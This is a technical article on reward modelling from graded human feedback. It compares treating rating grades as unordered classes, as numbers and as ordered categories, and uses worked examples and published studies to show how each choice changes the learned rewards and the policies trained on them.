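# Learning rewards from graded human feedback: grades as classes, as numbers and as ordered categories

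## Grades, rewards and the kinds of measurement scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers need it most where no program can check an answer. A test can show whether code runs, but only a reader can judge whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why human feedback still matters. The judgement is very often a grade, which is a label from a short ordered list, such as 1 to 5 stars or "slightly better". Training requires numbers, so the developer has to decide what number a grade stands for. The developer can treat a grade as an unordered class, as a number, or as an interval of a hidden continuous score, and the choice can change which outputs the trained system favours. Econometricians, biostatisticians and psychometricians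 have argued over the same choice for decades.

### How people grade responses

A person can grade one response at a time or compare two. NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets contain both kinds of judgement, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference* how they collected them. Annotators read a prompt and two responses from language models. They graded each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness. Then they chose which response was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The researchers coded these choices as −1 to −3 when the first response was better and 1 to 3 when the second was.

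Annotators could not mark a pair as a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. They could decline to choose only if neither response was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. The rounded average can be 0 when annotators lean slightly in opposite directions, so the finished scale has seven steps, from −3 to 3, even though no annotator could choose 0.

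HelpSteer3-Preference, a later collection of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, also defines each helpfulness grade. A response gets a 5 if it is completely in the spirit of the request, a 4 if it is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, a 3 if it misses the overall goal in some way, a 2 if it is borderline and a 1 if it is useless. Comparisons should match these grades, with "slightly better" for a difference in helpfulness of 0 to 1, "better" for 1 to 2 and "much better" for 2 or more.

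Other projects use different lists of options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses five, with "about the same" in the middle. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model, describes a five-level scale for comparing candidate responses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the general form as a scale with some number of strengths of preference in each direction, plus a middle level for responses that seem about equal or that the annotator cannot separate.

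Each format loses some information. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only picks a winner supplies a single bit of information and cannot add that both candidates were bad. Grading each response can show that both were bad, but grades are coarse. In 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them. People also don't always repeat their judgments. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs a second time, they picked the same side in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first answered "much better" (73.9%), and in 58.6% of those where they had first answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that the stated strength of a preference gives some indication of how firmly the person holds it.

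### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

People can grade thousands of responses, but training a language model involves far more, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to score them. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers often build it by copying the language model and adding a final layer with a single output (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). They fit it to the human judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. In this last stage, the language model is called the policy, which means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

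Most reward models that learn from comparisons use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 in the winner's favour gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the model, a developer minimises −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. This loss is small when the reward model gives the winner a much higher reward than the loser.

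Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions under which the formula holds. They suppose that every response has one true reward, that each annotator perceives it with a personal error, and that the annotator picks whichever of two responses looks better. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, and the closely related Thurstone model if the errors are normally distributed.

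The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues show that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The size of a difference matters because it is the log-odds that one response beats the other. The model can learn these sizes only because annotators disagree. If everyone always picked the better response, small and large differences in reward would produce the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this point and warn that it depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

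### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. Their test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), proposing that there are several kinds of measurement. A scale's kind depends on how far its numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

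On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and any relabelling will do as long as different things keep different labels. An ordinal scale records order. The hardness scale for minerals is Stevens's example, and it allows any monotone transformation, that is, any relabelling that keeps the order, whatever it does to the gaps. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with temperature in Celsius. Here one may multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, and nothing else. (Stevens's fourth kind, the ratio scale, also has a true zero, as length does.)

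Grades are at least ordinal, since "mostly helpful" is better than "partially helpful". It is hard to tell from the form whether they are more than that, because the HelpSteer3 definitions don't establish that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. However, the rule that ties "much better" to a difference of 2 or more relies on equal steps, because it treats a pair graded 1 and 3 the same as a pair graded 3 and 5.

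The distinction matters when we average grades. Suppose two policies answer the same three prompts, and the first earns grades of 3, 3 and 3 while the second earns 2, 2 and 4. The first policy has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. If we relabel grades 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, which keeps their order, the first policy still averages 3 but the second now averages 4. The medians are 3 and 2 under both labelings. Multiplying all the grades by 10 and adding 5 would not change which policy has the higher average, because each average would also be multiplied by 10 and increased by 5.

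Skalse and colleagues cite a general result that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Preferences based on expected value stay the same if all the values are multiplied by the same positive number, with or without adding a constant, but no other changes to the values preserve them.

Stevens wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means on ordinal scales, but he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. In his view, the resulting error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Many statisticians found even this too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that later users of Stevens's categories ignored both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of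 Measurement*, reports the standard reply to Stevens, that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, not about where the numbers came from. Hand himself thinks much depends on whether the analyst wants to represent something real or only to predict.

The reply does not settle much for reward learning. A computer can average any column of numbers, but two developers who label the same five grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 can train different policies. If grades carry only order, neither labelling is more correct than the other.

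Averaging grades therefore relies on a stronger claim about the people who gave them. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research group, states this claim for happiness scores out of 10. Each one-point step must stand for the same change in feeling, and each score must mean the same thing for different people and at different times. The paper tentatively concludes that happiness scores come close enough to meeting these conditions. Its evidence is about happiness, so it doesn't show whether grades for a chatbot's answers do too.

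### What training does with the reward

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward need only be right up to a monotone transformation, since its purpose is to identify the better response. They have in mind methods such as sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The argument is sound for these methods, because any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards leads to the same choice.

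RLHF usually works differently, in two respects. First, people disagree about a single response, so its reward often has to summarise a spread of grades, and an average is the obvious summary. Second, training does not simply hunt for the top response. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. For one prompt, with q(y) as the probability of response y under the reference policy and p(y) as its probability under the new one, the objective is

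Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q, and the positive number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

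This objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put the two sums together. The objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and the distribution just given. Only the divergence depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula remains a standard starting point; *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it.

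A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels against Z, but a change of unit does not. Doubling every reward turns exp(r/β) into exp(2r/β), just as halving β would. The table shows this for three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Rewards | β | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
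| 0, 1, 2 | ½ | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 |

The last row keeps the order of the first but widens the upper gap, and no choice of β can undo that. A developer can correct for a reward in the wrong unit by tuning β, but wrong spacing is more serious because it changes which improvements the policy pursues.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect can be. If people would prefer one response to an already good reference answer 99% of the time, and a second response 99.9% of the time, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Training with raw Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 1 nevertheless multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. The factor falls to about 1.01 if the developer first replaces each reward with the logarithm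 of the probability of beating the reference answer. This transformation is monotone, so both rewards rank all responses identically and no test of ranking accuracy could distinguish them.

### Two responses, two hundred grades

We can compare the readings of a grade on the same data with a small invented example. One hundred people grade response A from 1 to 5, and one hundred grade response B.

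| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 8 | 50 | 33 | 7 |
| Response B | 25 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 40 |

Most people find A acceptable or fairly good, but they are split on B. Which response is better depends on which of the three readings of a grade is used.

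## Grades as unordered classes

The reading that assumes least treats the five grades as five labels in no particular order, the way an image classifier treats "cat", "dog" and "horse". Statisticians call the usual model multinomial logistic regression, and machine-learning researchers call it a softmax classifier. For each response the network computes one score per grade, s₁ to s₅, and converts the scores into probabilities:

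P(grade k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₅)].

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one graded response is −log P(observed grade). The average loss over many grades of the same response is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies. A flexible softmax model fitted to the two hundred grades above would therefore reproduce the frequencies in the table, predicting, for example, a 50% chance that A gets a 3 and a 40% chance that B gets a 5.

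B has a higher predicted chance of getting a 5 (40% against 7%), but A has a higher chance of avoiding a 1 (98% against 75%), so which response is better depends on which of these matters more to the developer. The model can't determine this, because its loss ignores the order of the grades. Swapping the labels 2 and 5 throughout the data would not change how well the model fits. To get a reward, someone has to assign a value to each grade, and the reward can then be the average value under the predicted probabilities.

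Skipping this step and using s₅, the score for the top grade, as the reward would be a mistake. Adding the same amount to all five scores of a response leaves its probabilities unchanged, so s₅ can be higher for one response than for another even when the model predicts identical grades for both. Only differences between a response's scores are meaningful. For example, s₅ − s₄ is the log-odds of a 5 against a 4.

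The softmax model also has more parameters to learn than a model that uses the order. Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, count the parameters for Q features and K grades. The softmax model needs (Q + 1)(K − 1), because every grade except one reference grade has its own weight for each feature. The ordered logit, a threshold model that gives each feature a single weight, needs Q + K − 1. With ten features and five grades, the softmax model has 44 parameters and the ordered logit has 14. In a reward model whose final layer reads 4,096 features, the counts are 16,388 and 4,100, both tiny compared with the billions of weights in the rest of the network. The difference probably matters most for rare grades, because the softmax model must learn a separate set of weights for each one from few examples.

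### Near misses and far misses

Suppose that an annotator gives a response a 4, and that two models had made these forecasts:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Cross-entropy | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.386 | 0.505 |
| Far miss | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.386 | 1.275 |

The first model predicted a 3 and the second predicted a 1. Both gave the true grade a probability of 0.25, and cross-entropy depends only on that probability, so they receive the same loss.

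The ranked probability score, which comes from weather forecasting, tells them apart. Let F(k) be the predicted probability of grade k or lower, and let y be the observed grade. The score is

Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]², summed over k = 1 to K − 1,

where 1(y ≤ k) equals 1 if the observed grade is k or lower and 0 otherwise. With five grades there are four terms, one for each place where the scale can be cut in two. The far miss does badly because it is wrong at the first three cuts, whereas the near miss is badly wrong only at the third.

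A forecast that puts all its probability on one grade gets a score equal to the number of steps by which it misses, with every step counted equally. *Ordered Classes and Incomplete Examples in Classification* recommends the same count as the default loss for ordered classes, and points out that the guess with the lowest expected loss is sometimes not the most probable class. For example, Response B's most common grade is 5, but a guess of 4 is wrong by 1.45 steps on average and a guess of 5 by 1.65.

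This equal weighting does not always affect the forecast. Cross-entropy and the ranked probability score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two losses lead to the same forecast. They lead to different forecasts when data are limited or the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because they then favour different errors.

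### Human-Residual Steering

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, October 2026) directly compares the two losses on judges, which are language models that rate responses. A judge reads a response and assigns a probability to each possible rating as the next piece of text, so it already produces a distribution over grades. That distribution is often a poor match for the spread of grades that people give.

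Their method keeps the judge's weights fixed. A small added module takes the judge's original rating scores and its internal state at one layer, and predicts a correction to that state. The correction is a mixture of learned directions, usually eight. The judge's remaining layers then process the corrected state. The module learns from individual annotators' ratings rather than averages or majority votes. The researchers train it with the ranked probability score when the labels are ordered and with cross-entropy when they are not.

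The researchers tested the method on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them with ordered grades, including HelpSteer2 helpfulness and the code comparisons in HelpSteer3. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted distribution and the histogram of human ratings, which is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.83 when they do not overlap. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut the average distance from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only recalibrates the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377, and the new method beat all such methods on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning the judge's weights did slightly better, at 0.338, but trained about 88 times as many parameters. When the researchers computed the corrections from the test items' own human ratings, the distance fell to 0.179, so the hard part is predicting the right correction for a new response.

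Better distributions also gave better single scores. On the 11 ordered benchmarks, the rank correlation between the judge's expected rating and the average human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579. But the learned corrections transfer poorly between benchmarks. On seven benchmarks with five grades, modules trained on a different benchmark had a worse average ranked probability score (0.850) than modules trained on the same one (0.473).

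To isolate the effect of the loss, Lyu and colleagues retrained the module with cross-entropy on the ordered benchmarks and kept everything else the same. Training on the ranked probability score gave a lower average Jensen–Shannon distance than cross-entropy (0.370 against 0.389). It was better on all 11 benchmarks, ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and in 39 of 42 comparisons across four judges. The advantage almost vanished when the researchers scored each forecast against individual annotators' ratings. Training on the ranked probability score then improved that score by an average of only 0.002, with better results on eight benchmarks and worse results on three. For example, it did better on HelpSteer2 (0.638 against 0.649, where lower is better) but worse on the HelpSteer3 code comparisons (0.694 against 0.685).

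It is odd that a loss clearly improves a measure it does not target and barely improves the one it does. Part of the reason may be that the Jensen–Shannon distance is not a proper score when the histogram comes from only a few people. In the extreme case, if each response has one annotator, who gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 otherwise, forecasting a 4 with certainty gives a smaller expected distance than any other forecast, including the true probabilities. The ordered benchmarks have about three ratings per response, so the problem is milder there, but the score on individual ratings is still the safer guide to calibration. On that score, cross-entropy loses very little by ignoring the order.

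### Number tokens as classes

A reward model can also treat grades as classes when its training data contains no grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which learns from comparisons with a winner and a loser. The reward model prompts a language model to score a response from 1 to 9, then takes the probability of each of the nine digits as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. This is a softmax over nine classes with no new parameters.

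Order enters in one place, the training loss. Imagine drawing one grade at random from the winner's distribution and one from the loser's. Training maximises the probability that the winner's draw is higher:

P(winner preferred) = Σ P(winner's grade = i) · P(loser's grade < i), summed over i = 1 to 9.

For the two responses in the invented example, a random grade for B exceeds a random grade for A 47% of the time, A's exceeds B's 39% of the time, and the other 14% are ties. Relabelling the grades as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 would change none of these figures, so this loss depends only on the order of the grades. The reward computed afterwards also depends on the distances between them, because it is the expected grade, the average of the numbers 1 to 9 weighted by their probabilities. It treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, which the comparisons can't confirm.

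The comparisons also don't tie a 7 to any particular level of quality. Moving a little of the winner's probability from grade k to grade k + 1 never lowers the objective, and raises it in proportion to the loser's probability of grade k. Training therefore pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, and only conflicting comparisons counteract this.

To give the grades a fixed meaning, the researchers labelled each response bad, normal or good and matched these labels to grades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Their first version, region tuning, counts only pairs of draws in which both grades fall in the labelled regions. If the winner is good and the loser is bad, the winner is already ahead in every such pair, so the loss does not favour a 9 over a 7. The final version, region flooding tuning, extends the counted area into a triangle, so that raising the winner's grade or lowering the loser's again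 reduces the loss. Removing this extension lowered accuracy on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points.

The 32-billion-parameter version without quality labels averaged 74.2 across four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Replacing its loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. At this size, the quality labels did not improve the average score (73.9), but they did improve calibration. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 26.7% for the base language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after region flooding tuning. The researchers measured this on the three broad quality levels, using reference labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Since GPT-4o had also supplied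 most of the quality labels for general training data, some of the improvement may be better agreement with GPT-4o.

In another experiment relevant to softmax models, the researchers trained a plain classifier on the labels bad, normal and good. It scored 54.3 when they used its most probable class as the reward, and 70.6 when they assigned the classes the values 2, 5 and 8 and used the probability-weighted average. Changing the way they turned probabilities into a reward thus added 16 points. The full method scored only 3.3 points more, and even that gap is hard to attribute to order, because the full method differs in both its loss and its number of classes (nine instead of three).

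A softmax over digit tokens may also contain some order before any training on grades. Kasa, Goel and colleagues, in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, distinguish explicit methods, which build order into the loss, from implicit ones, which rely on what a pretrained language model has already learned about the meaning of the labels. A language model has been pretrained on a great deal of text in which 8 is more than 7, while a new output layer with nine unnamed classes starts without any such information.

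### What ignoring the order costs

Biostatisticians have studied how much ignoring the order of outcomes worsens predictions about patients. Campbell and Donner (1989), in *Classification Efficiency of Multinomial Logistic Regression Relative to Ordinal Logistic Regression*, contrast an ordered set of outcomes (well, nonfatal heart attack, fatal heart attack) with an unordered one (well, death from heart attack, death from cancer). For the ordered set, one would expect a model that uses the order to make fewer mistakes.

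Campbell (1986), in *Asymptotic Error Rates Of Classification Procedures When The Response Variable Is Ordinal*, set out to measure this advantage. The thesis assumes normally distributed features, for which there is a known best set of boundaries between the classes. It compares procedures by how much their errors in estimating those boundaries raise the misclassification rate in large samples. Softmax models fit this scheme, but Campbell had to leave the ordered logit out of the efficiency comparison because its boundaries are not estimates of the best ones.

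Contrary to expectation, Campbell, Donner and Webster (1991), in *Are ordinal models useful for classification?*, found in simulations that ordinal models classified less accurately than softmax models under a variety of conditions, and concluded that they offered no advantage for classification. Later simulations reached the opposite conclusion by fitting only models that suited each data set. The results can disagree because a model that uses the order also makes assumptions about how features act on it, and these can be wrong even when the order is right. *Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction* reports the advice that ordered models are preferable when the order is certain, but become less realistic as the number of levels or predictors grows. The concern about predictors applies to reward models, which have thousands of them.

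A reward depends on the probabilities of all the grades, not just on which grade is most likely, so classification accuracy is also the wrong test for it. Edlinger and colleagues tested the predicted probabilities, using simulated data and a study of coronary artery disease with five levels of severity. One of their measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are as spread out as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme. When the data came from a softmax model, ordered models that give each feature one effect across the whole scale often produced poor probabilities, even with a large data set. When the data came from an ordered logit, the softmax model's probabilities were only modestly biased. The softmax model's weakness was overfitting in small samples. On balance, Edlinger and colleagues recommend it for ordered outcomes, although it needs a lot of data.

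This evidence somewhat favours softmax for reward modelling, at least where grades are plentiful. But it comes from models with a few fixed features, and a neural network that learns its own features can overfit in ways these simulations do not cover.

### The stereotype model

There is a compromise between a separate set of weights for every grade and a single set for all of them. The statistician J. A. Anderson proposed it in 1984 as the stereotype model. Fernandez, Liu and Costilla (2019), in *A method for ordinal outcomes*, write it as

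log [P(grade k) / P(grade 1)] = α_k + φ_k · u,

where u is a weighted sum of the features, α_k is a constant for each grade, and the φs are grade scores that rise from φ₁ = 0 to φ_K = 1. The general softmax model would have a different weighted sum for each grade. Here all grades share one, and the data determine how far apart the grades lie along it. With ten features and five grades the model has 17 parameters, close to the ordered logit's 14.

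The sum u gives each response a single number, which could serve as a reward. Raising u by 1 raises the log-odds of the top grade against the bottom grade by 1. Fernandez and colleagues fitted the model to course feedback from 70 students, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and obtained grade scores of 0, 0.252, 0.748, 0.946 and 1. The step from "disagree" to the neutral answer was about nine times as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". When two scores are this close, the features barely distinguish the two grades, and an analyst might merge them. The scores measure how well features separate the grades, not how much better one grade is than another, so close scores don't show that people value the two grades almost equally.

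If the analyst does not force the scores φ to rise, the fit also checks the order of the grades, since scores in the wrong order suggest that the features do not follow the scale. When the scores are equally spaced, the stereotype model becomes the adjacent-category model, in which each feature has the same effect on the log-odds of every grade against the one below it.

A stereotype model with ordered scores cannot reproduce the grade distributions of both response A and response B, whatever its features. Under such a model, the ratio of B's probability to A's can only rise or only fall from grade 1 to grade 5. In the table, it falls from 12.5 at grade 1 to 0.2 at grade 3, then rises to 5.7 at grade 5. A softmax model can reproduce both distributions, which matters if a developer wants to know that a response divides people.

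### Answers that have no place in the order

If annotators can choose "cannot judge" as well as the grades 1 to 5, the sixth answer has no place on the scale. Coding it as 0 would rank it below the lowest grade, and coding it as 3 would treat it as a middling one. A six-class softmax model avoids both errors. It gives the probability that an annotator declines to judge, and rescaling the other five probabilities to add up to 1 gives the predicted grades among those who do judge. A model can also include the sixth answer and still keep the order of the five grades. *Multinomial Link Models* (Wang, Tong and Yang, 2023) proposes "two-group" models that include missing or unknown responses alongside the other categories.

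The same is true of the reasons annotators give for rejecting a response, such as "unsafe", "wrong language" or "factually false". A developer might rank these by seriousness, but the ranking would be a policy decision, and the features of the text might not follow it. In *Ordinal Classifiers Can Fail on Repetitive Class Structures*, Lausser, Schäfer and Kestler report that a wrong assumption about order can reduce a classifier's ability to detect the classes. In *Identifying the Most Appropriate Order for Categorical Responses*, Wang and Yang treat the order as part of the model and choose the one that fits best. They show that this can recover a true order where one exists. A chosen order may also predict better than an unordered model when there is no true order, so good predictions alone do not prove that the answers form a scale.

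The middle option in a comparison needs the same care if it also covers pairs that the annotator cannot decide between, as it does in Afsharrad and colleagues' scale. "About equal" belongs halfway between preferring one response and preferring the other, but an annotator who cannot follow either response has given no evidence that they are equally good. If the form records both replies as the same option, no model can separate them afterwards.

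## Grades as numbers

The quickest way to turn a grade into a reward is to use the number itself, so a grade of 4 becomes a target reward of 4. The reward model outputs a single number r for each response, and training minimises the squared error (r − y)², where y is the grade a person gave. This is ordinary least-squares regression on features computed by a language model.

### What squared error learns

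Suppose that many people grade the same response and that their grades average m. The average loss is

E[(r − y)²] = (r − m)² + Var(y).

The second term is the variance of the grades, which doesn't depend on r. The first term is zero when r = m, so a flexible model with enough data learns the average grade of each response. The derivation works for any five numbers a developer assigns to the five grades, and the reward is then the average of the numbers a response receives. The derivation doesn't assume that the grades are equally spaced or follow a normal distribution.

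In the example of the two hundred grades, response A averages 3.35 and so does response B. A policy trained on these rewards would have no reason to favour either. The tie disappears as soon as one label changes:

| Numbers for the five grades | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.35 | 3.35 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 3.56 | 4.55 | B |
| −5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.23 | 1.85 | A |

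All three rows keep the order of the grades. The second suits a developer who cares most about excellent responses, and the third suits one who mainly wants to avoid terrible ones. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against A by 2.7 under the second row, and the odds of A against B by 4.0 under the third.

A softmax model would produce the same table if the developer used its expected grade as the reward. But because the softmax model predicts all five probabilities, the developer can change the number assigned to each grade after training, whereas a regression model has to be trained again.

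The regression model's predictions also don't show that B divides people. Responses with a predicted grade of 3.35 can indeed average 3.35, but the prediction includes no probability of a 1 or a 5. The developer can add probabilities by assuming normal noise around the prediction, since minimising squared error is the same as fitting a normal distribution with a constant variance. For B this works badly even with the correct variance. The normal curve gives a 23% chance of a grade near 3, which only 10% of people chose, and puts 14% of its probability below 0.5 or above 5.5, where there are no grades.

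### Compression and unequal noise

A scale from 1 to 5 has a floor and a ceiling, and average grades bunch up near both. To see by how much, suppose each annotator forms an impression of a response on a continuous scale. The annotator gives a 5 if the impression is above 4.5, a 4 if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down to a 1 if it is below 1.5. This is a threshold model, and the impression is the latent score. Suppose too that different annotators' impressions of the same response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

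Raising a response's average latent score from 3 to 4 raises its expected grade by 0.93. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.69, from 5 to 6 adds 0.31, and from 6 to 7 adds only 0.07. A policy trained on expected grades therefore gains three times as much from the first improvement as from the third. These diminishing returns come from the lack of a grade above 5, and a form with seven grades would produce them at a different point. Some developers may still want them, because they think the difference between mediocre and good matters more than the difference between good and excellent.

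The ends of the scale also limit how much people can disagree. If grades from 1 to 5 average m, their variance cannot exceed (m − 1)(5 − m). The limit is 4 when the average is 3, but only 0.39 when it is 4.9. Least squares assumes constant variance, which can't hold across the whole scale and can fail in the middle too. A's grades have a variance of 0.65 and B's have a variance of 2.73, so it takes about four times as many grades to estimate B's average as precisely as A's. Squared error weights every grade equally despite this difference. With plenty of data the averages still come out right, but with little data the model uses the grades inefficiently.

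### False alarms, misses and reversals

Psychologists usually analyse grades as numbers. They call a question with ordered answers a Likert item, and they call a method that treats those answers as numbers a metric model. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. All of the articles that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction by the psychologist Matti Vuorre, gives the number of these articles as 68.

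Liddell and Kruschke then showed that metric models can find a difference where there is none (a false alarm), overlook a real one (a miss), or get its direction wrong. They explain all three with a graph of the average grade against the mean and spread of the latent score, which Kruschke also printed in a 2018 blog post announcing the article. The threshold model described above can produce the same three errors:

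| Response | Mean latent score | Standard deviation | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 4.62 |
| Q | 5 | 2 | 4.23 |
| R | 5.5 | 2 | 4.44 |
| S | 6 | 2 | 4.62 |

P and Q have the same mean latent score, but P gets a higher expected grade, which is a false alarm. S is one point better than P on the latent scale, but their expected grades are equal, which is a miss. R is better than P but gets a lower expected grade, which is a reversal. The grade ceiling causes all three errors. People who are very impressed by a response cannot grade it above 5, while people who dislike it can go down to 1, so more disagreement lowers the average grade near the top of the scale. Near the bottom it raises the average, and in the exact middle of a symmetrical scale it has no effect.

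These thresholds are equally spaced, so correct spacing alone does not prevent the errors. In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list three causes: unequal variance, unequal psychological distances between the answers (the most important, in their view), and answers that are far from normally distributed. A metric model sometimes gives no sign of these errors. According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several items does not prevent them either.

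Reversals occur in real data as well. In *Ordinal Models*, Vuorre compares the star ratings of two films. A t-test, which treats stars as numbers, puts the second film ahead by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.23). An ordered probit, a threshold model with normal noise, was fitted with a separate mean and spread for each film. It puts the second film behind by 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31). Both differences are statistically significant. Vuorre admits cherry-picking the example and adds that nobody knows how often such conflicts happen.

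It isn't obvious that the t-test is wrong. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true latent means and can check which analysis got them wrong. With films, the second one did get more stars on average, and the ordered probit's ranking depends on the assumption that a normal distribution underlies the ratings. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) presents a similar pair of films, and a reader replied that he would still buy the one that the ordered probit ranked lower. Kruschke answered that the latent mean should not be the only guide to a film's quality, because the spread also matters and because people choose which films to rate, which makes the ratings a non-random sample of opinion. His main evidence for the ordered probit is that it reproduces the observed ratings much better than the t-test's normal curves do.

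The same problem arises in reward modeling whenever people agree about one response and disagree about another. Squared error is the right loss if the developer wants the response that would get the highest average grade. But if the grades only roughly measure a quality that continues above 5, a model trained with squared error can rank responses wrongly, however much data it has.

### How many grades a comparison needs

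Treating grades as numbers can also waste data when researchers use human grades to test whether one language model writes better than another. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured this waste by simulation. They fitted ordered probit models to existing human ratings of generated text to get realistic thresholds and levels of disagreement. They then simulated comparisons of two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination and counted how often each method found a significant difference.

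The ordinal model found the difference more often than the linear model throughout. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when the true difference was small and the ratings were noisy, which is usually the case. In the real data sets, 9 of the 12 differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. A researcher with 100 texts and 3 ratings each would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings were unusually consistent.

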